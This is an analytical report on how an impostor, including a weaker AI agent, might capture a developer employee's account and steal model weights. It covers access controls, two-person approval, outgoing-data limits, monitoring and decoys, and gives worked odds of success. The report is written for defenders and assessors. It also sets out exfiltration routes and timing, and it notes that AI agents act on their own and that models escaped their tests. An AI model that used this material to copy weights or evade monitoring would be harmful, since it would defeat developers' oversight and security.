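| Limits on outgoing data | Copy ordinary files | Copy research documents in seconds | Copy a small part of the weights before an alarm |
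| Monitoring | Opening any code would look strange | Reading thousands of unrelated files would look strange | Theft could resemble normal work |

Under role-based access, each employee gets only the permissions their job requires. A recruiter's account is still useful to an impostor, because recruiters have an everyday reason to write to engineers and send them attachments. The developer should therefore check internal messages as carefully as external ones.

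RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Job titles can also be a misleading guide to who has access. Experts told RAND that some people in operations or the legal department may have emergency access to very sensitive material, such as all the encryption keys. RAND worries that some of these departments know less about technology and are easier to attack. An assessor should ask for a count of every account that can reach the weights, including emergency accounts.

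If sessions work only on company-managed computers, the attacker needs to run code on the employee's laptop. Anthropic lets its computers run only approved programs and says this blocks less sophisticated malware. Engineers are the hardest group to protect this way because their job involves installing new code, which is how the TanStack malware reached OpenAI.

Anthropic requires two-person authorisation for access to its model weights. An employee who needs them must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who controlled the employee's account would also have to deceive the approver, or wait for a genuine approval and misuse it.

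An attacker with control of an engineer's account could reach the weights by changing a program that already reads them. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some of these code changes and uses Claude to help review routine ones. A developer can test its reviewers by submitting false requests and harmless but suspicious code changes, then counting how many they accept. It should also count how many requests each approver handles in a day, since someone who approves fifty may stop reading them.

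At RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. A researcher can run and train the model without opening the weights file. The software needs careful design. In RAND's example, someone could copy all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time.

An attacker who couldn't copy the weights could still use the model through an engineer's account while the account stayed open, perhaps without the safeguards that apply to customers. That access might be enough for a weaker agent that needed a stronger model's help with only one task. The developer should therefore monitor how employees use its models as well as who accesses the weights.

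**Limits on outgoing data.** The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, an attacker could copy them in about four and a half hours. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take 18.5 days, and an attacker could copy less than 3% of the file in a 12-hour session.

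RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to normal work, while others thought them ineffective and disruptive. This is partly because a popular model legitimately sends out a lot of data. A billion replies a day at 2 kilobytes each would also come to 2 terabytes. A single company-wide limit would therefore leave plenty of room for theft, so the developer needs a separate limit for each route out of the protected network.

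Anthropic had put preliminary limits in place by May 2025. It expected to lower them over time, with the goal that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected.

**Monitoring.** The security team can look for behaviour that is unusual for the account's owner. It can also plant decoys, such as false credentials that no employee has a reason to use. Anthropic says it does both. Decoys should work well against a weaker agent, which has to explore an unfamiliar network and may try whatever it finds. The administrator's account is the hardest to monitor because its owner handles the weights legitimately. A developer can test monitoring and the limits on outgoing data together by having a tester try to copy out a harmless file as large as the weights, and should record how much data leaves before someone stops the transfer.

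### What developers claim and who has checked

Anthropic's 2025 document contains the most specific public claims about these controls. The company introduced them with Claude Opus 4 under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic reports more than 100 security controls in its announcement, and the standard requires it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

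The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's third class of attacker, by contrast, includes insiders with significant access, such as a senior member of the research team.

This exclusion matters for impersonation because a criminal who takes over an administrator's account is an outsider with the permissions of an insider whom the standard doesn't promise to stop. Anthropic does list phishing among the attacks it considered. The standard doesn't mention AI agents acting on their own, although a weaker agent's abilities would probably be closest to those of the criminal groups.

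Anthropic says it uses hardware keys for multi-factor authentication, but doesn't say whether any employee can use a code as a fallback. Attackers could also target employees of the companies that host its models. Anthropic requires these companies to have security equivalent to its own, but its list of requirements for them includes multi-factor authentication without specifying hardware keys, so an assessor should ask which methods the companies accept.

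Outside auditors examined Anthropic for several general security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Other outsiders reviewed the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also pays security testers to attack its systems, but its document doesn't report how far they got, how often an approver accepted a false request or how much data could leave before an alarm. A certificate shows that a company follows a recognised security programme, but a failed attempt to steal a test file would be stronger evidence that the controls work.

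OpenAI's claims are less detailed. It told Reuters in November 2026 that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. In a post quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), it announced that researchers from the firm Cathedral Systems would test its defences. It also raised its rewards for reporting flaws to as much as $172,000. The results of these tests could give an assessor the necessary evidence, which the announcement alone does not provide.

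Independent researchers told the New York Times that they had found flaws at OpenAI that let them read employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed internal code. The story, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reports their complaint that OpenAI at first disregarded the findings. OpenAI said it took immediate action on flaws that outside researchers raised. None of the flaws in the story exposed model weights.

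Google's 2018 statement about security keys gives no information about approvals, separate networks or limits on outgoing data at Google DeepMind.

### The dispute over access inside OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been warning executives and the board about weak security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), cited five people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

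Reuters' sources said some employees considered the controls so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The sources also said researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security review of each change, Mediafax reports.

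OpenAI says the shared repository contains only part of its code and doesn't include the model weights or other critical details of its models. It says much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of the five sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also says it regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

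The two descriptions are compatible, because an attacker who took over an engineer's account could have reached a large amount of code and research without reaching the weights. The sources are anonymous and partly describe the past, while OpenAI has an obvious interest in reassuring the public. Neither side has published anything that would let an outsider confirm where the weights are or who can access them. The code could also help an attacker get further if it shows how the protected systems work or contains credentials for them.

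A criminal case from October 2026 shows how an internal AI tool could speed up such a search. US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Alfozan was a real employee and the charges are unproven, but an impostor with a captured account could ask such a tool similar questions. The developer should limit the tool's searches to what each employee's role allows and log the questions.

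OpenAI has started to respond. One source told Reuters that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure.

### Research secrets are easier to reach

A compromised account is more likely to expose a developer's methods for building models than the model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a developer generally can't isolate this knowledge in one file. It is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

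Most controls on weights protect such secrets less well. Many researchers need the information, so role-based access can't be as narrow. Limiting outgoing data hardly helps, because at 10 megabits per second a 5-megabyte research document takes four seconds to copy, compared with more than two weeks for the weights in the earlier example. An impostor on the phone might not need a login if a researcher is willing to discuss the work. RAND still considers the problem manageable and thinks most leading developers may already have the basic protections.

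According to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 about an intrusion but didn't make it public, on the grounds that no customer or partner data was affected. Some employees feared that China or another state might try to steal the company's technology, though executives believed the attackers had no links to a foreign government.

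Research secrets are worth less than weights to an agent that wants a stronger model immediately, because the agent would still have to train the model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. With the weights, the agent would need only the hardware to run the model. The secrets would be worth more to a rival company or a state, which could afford the training. An assessor should therefore estimate the risks of losing secrets and losing weights separately, and should not treat evidence that an impostor could read research documents as evidence that the impostor could take the weights.

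### A worked estimate

The following numbers are invented, and they only show how the links of an attack combine. Suppose a campaign has a 0.99 chance of convincing at least one employee. A convinced employee gives the attacker a usable session with probability 0.05, and that session leads to the weights with probability 0.05. The attacker then copies them out unseen with probability 0.1, which combines the last two of the five links. The chance of success is

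0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00025,

or about one in 4,000 for each campaign. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Chance per campaign | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00025 | 2.4% |
| The attacker always convinces someone (1.0 instead of 0.99) | 0.00025 | 2.5% |
| A weak help desk grants sessions easily (0.5 instead of 0.05) | 0.0025 | 22% |
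| Stricter limits on outgoing data (0.01 instead of 0.1) | 0.000025 | 0.25% |

Better persuasion adds almost nothing because the attacker already convinces someone in nearly every campaign. That assumed rate is reasonable for a campaign that contacts 50 people but too high for one aimed at three administrators. If the smaller campaign convinced someone only one time in ten, perfect persuasion would make it ten times as likely to succeed.

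A weak help desk multiplies the risk by ten because it raises the second number from 0.05 to 0.5. An assessor should therefore spend more effort measuring logins and resets than testing whether the newest model writes slightly better emails.

RAND's scores give a rough estimate of the risk without hardware keys. If an operation has an 80% chance of gaining a useful foothold, that figure can replace the first two numbers, making the estimated risk 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.004, or one in 250.

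The answer depends heavily on the invented inputs. If each of the last three numbers could be three times higher or lower, the chance per campaign could be anywhere from about one in 150 to one in 109,000. A developer could narrow this range considerably with the tests described above.

### Why repeated campaigns are not independent

The 2.4% figure for 100 campaigns depends on the assumption that each campaign's outcome is independent of the others. But an attacker who tries the same developer again meets the same login system and network. If device codes were blocked for everyone yesterday, they are probably still blocked today.

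Suppose the two figures of 0.05 are shares of developers rather than chances per attempt. One developer in twenty has a login gap that always yields a session, and one in twenty, independently, has a network in which a session always leads to the weights. One developer in 400 then has both weaknesses, and campaigns against the rest always fail. Each campaign against a developer with both weaknesses succeeds about 10% of the time, so ten campaigns have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

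The average chance of success per campaign is still 0.00025, but the chance that at least one of 100 campaigns against a randomly chosen developer will succeed falls from 2.4% to about 0.25%. Repetition helps the attacker much less on average, but the rare developer with both weaknesses is in serious danger. A developer needs to know whether it has both, and it can't learn that from an industry average.

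Later campaigns can be more dangerous because an attacker who fails may still learn the name of an approver or the wording of an internal form. Developers also add applications, hire people and make exceptions, so a route that was closed in spring may be open by autumn. But later campaigns can also be less likely to succeed, because a reported attempt can lead the security team to close the gap for everybody. The outcomes of campaigns spread over several developers or several years are closer to independent than those of a hundred campaigns against one company in a month.

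### The case that the path is workable

People who believe an impostor could reach the weights can point to the difference between a developer's rules and its daily practice. The controls protect the weights only if they cover every copy. In *Security*, a talk given after RAND published its levels, Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Even SL2 forbids keeping weights there. An attacker who tricked an engineer into running malware on such a laptop would not need an administrator's account or a second person's approval.

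Competition gives developers a reason to tolerate such exceptions. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of Abundant Security, told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and focused on beating its rivals. DT Next reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said the company seemed to have had "very bad security" and that others were not much better. Saxe and Kokotajlo were talking about security in general, after OpenAI's models had escaped from their tests, and neither said that an impostor could reach the weights.

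Even careful organisations are breached, and RAND lists severe cases at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. It also counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The developers it names are Meta and Mistral, and it doesn't attribute either leak to impersonation. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. An AI agent that can search code and documents quickly is well suited to finding such exceptions.

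### The case that it is not

The opposing case is that persuasion only gets an attacker to the start of a long technical task. An impostor who has fooled a recruiter must still get an engineer's or administrator's access, pass a check by a second person and move terabytes of data without setting off an alarm. A failure at any step can expose the whole attempt. Weaker AI agents also perform worst on long tasks with many dependent steps.

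Anthropic says that requiring a second person's approval makes the capture of any one account less likely to expose the weights, and that the size of the weights gives defenders an advantage. OpenAI says it keeps weights out of its shared repository, which would also make them harder to reach from a captured account. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every class of attacker, but others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

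No public case contradicts this view, but the public record is too incomplete for that to count for much.

Both sides could accept the same list of controls and still disagree about whether a particular developer applies them to every account and every copy of the weights. The developer can settle much of that question with a test that uses a harmless file in place of the weights. Testers with an open-weight agent try to steal the file from the accounts of a consenting recruiter, engineer and administrator in turn. If they succeed from the recruiter's or engineer's account, the optimistic case is wrong for that developer. If they fail from all three while the security team is working normally, the developer has better evidence that its controls work than any company has yet published.
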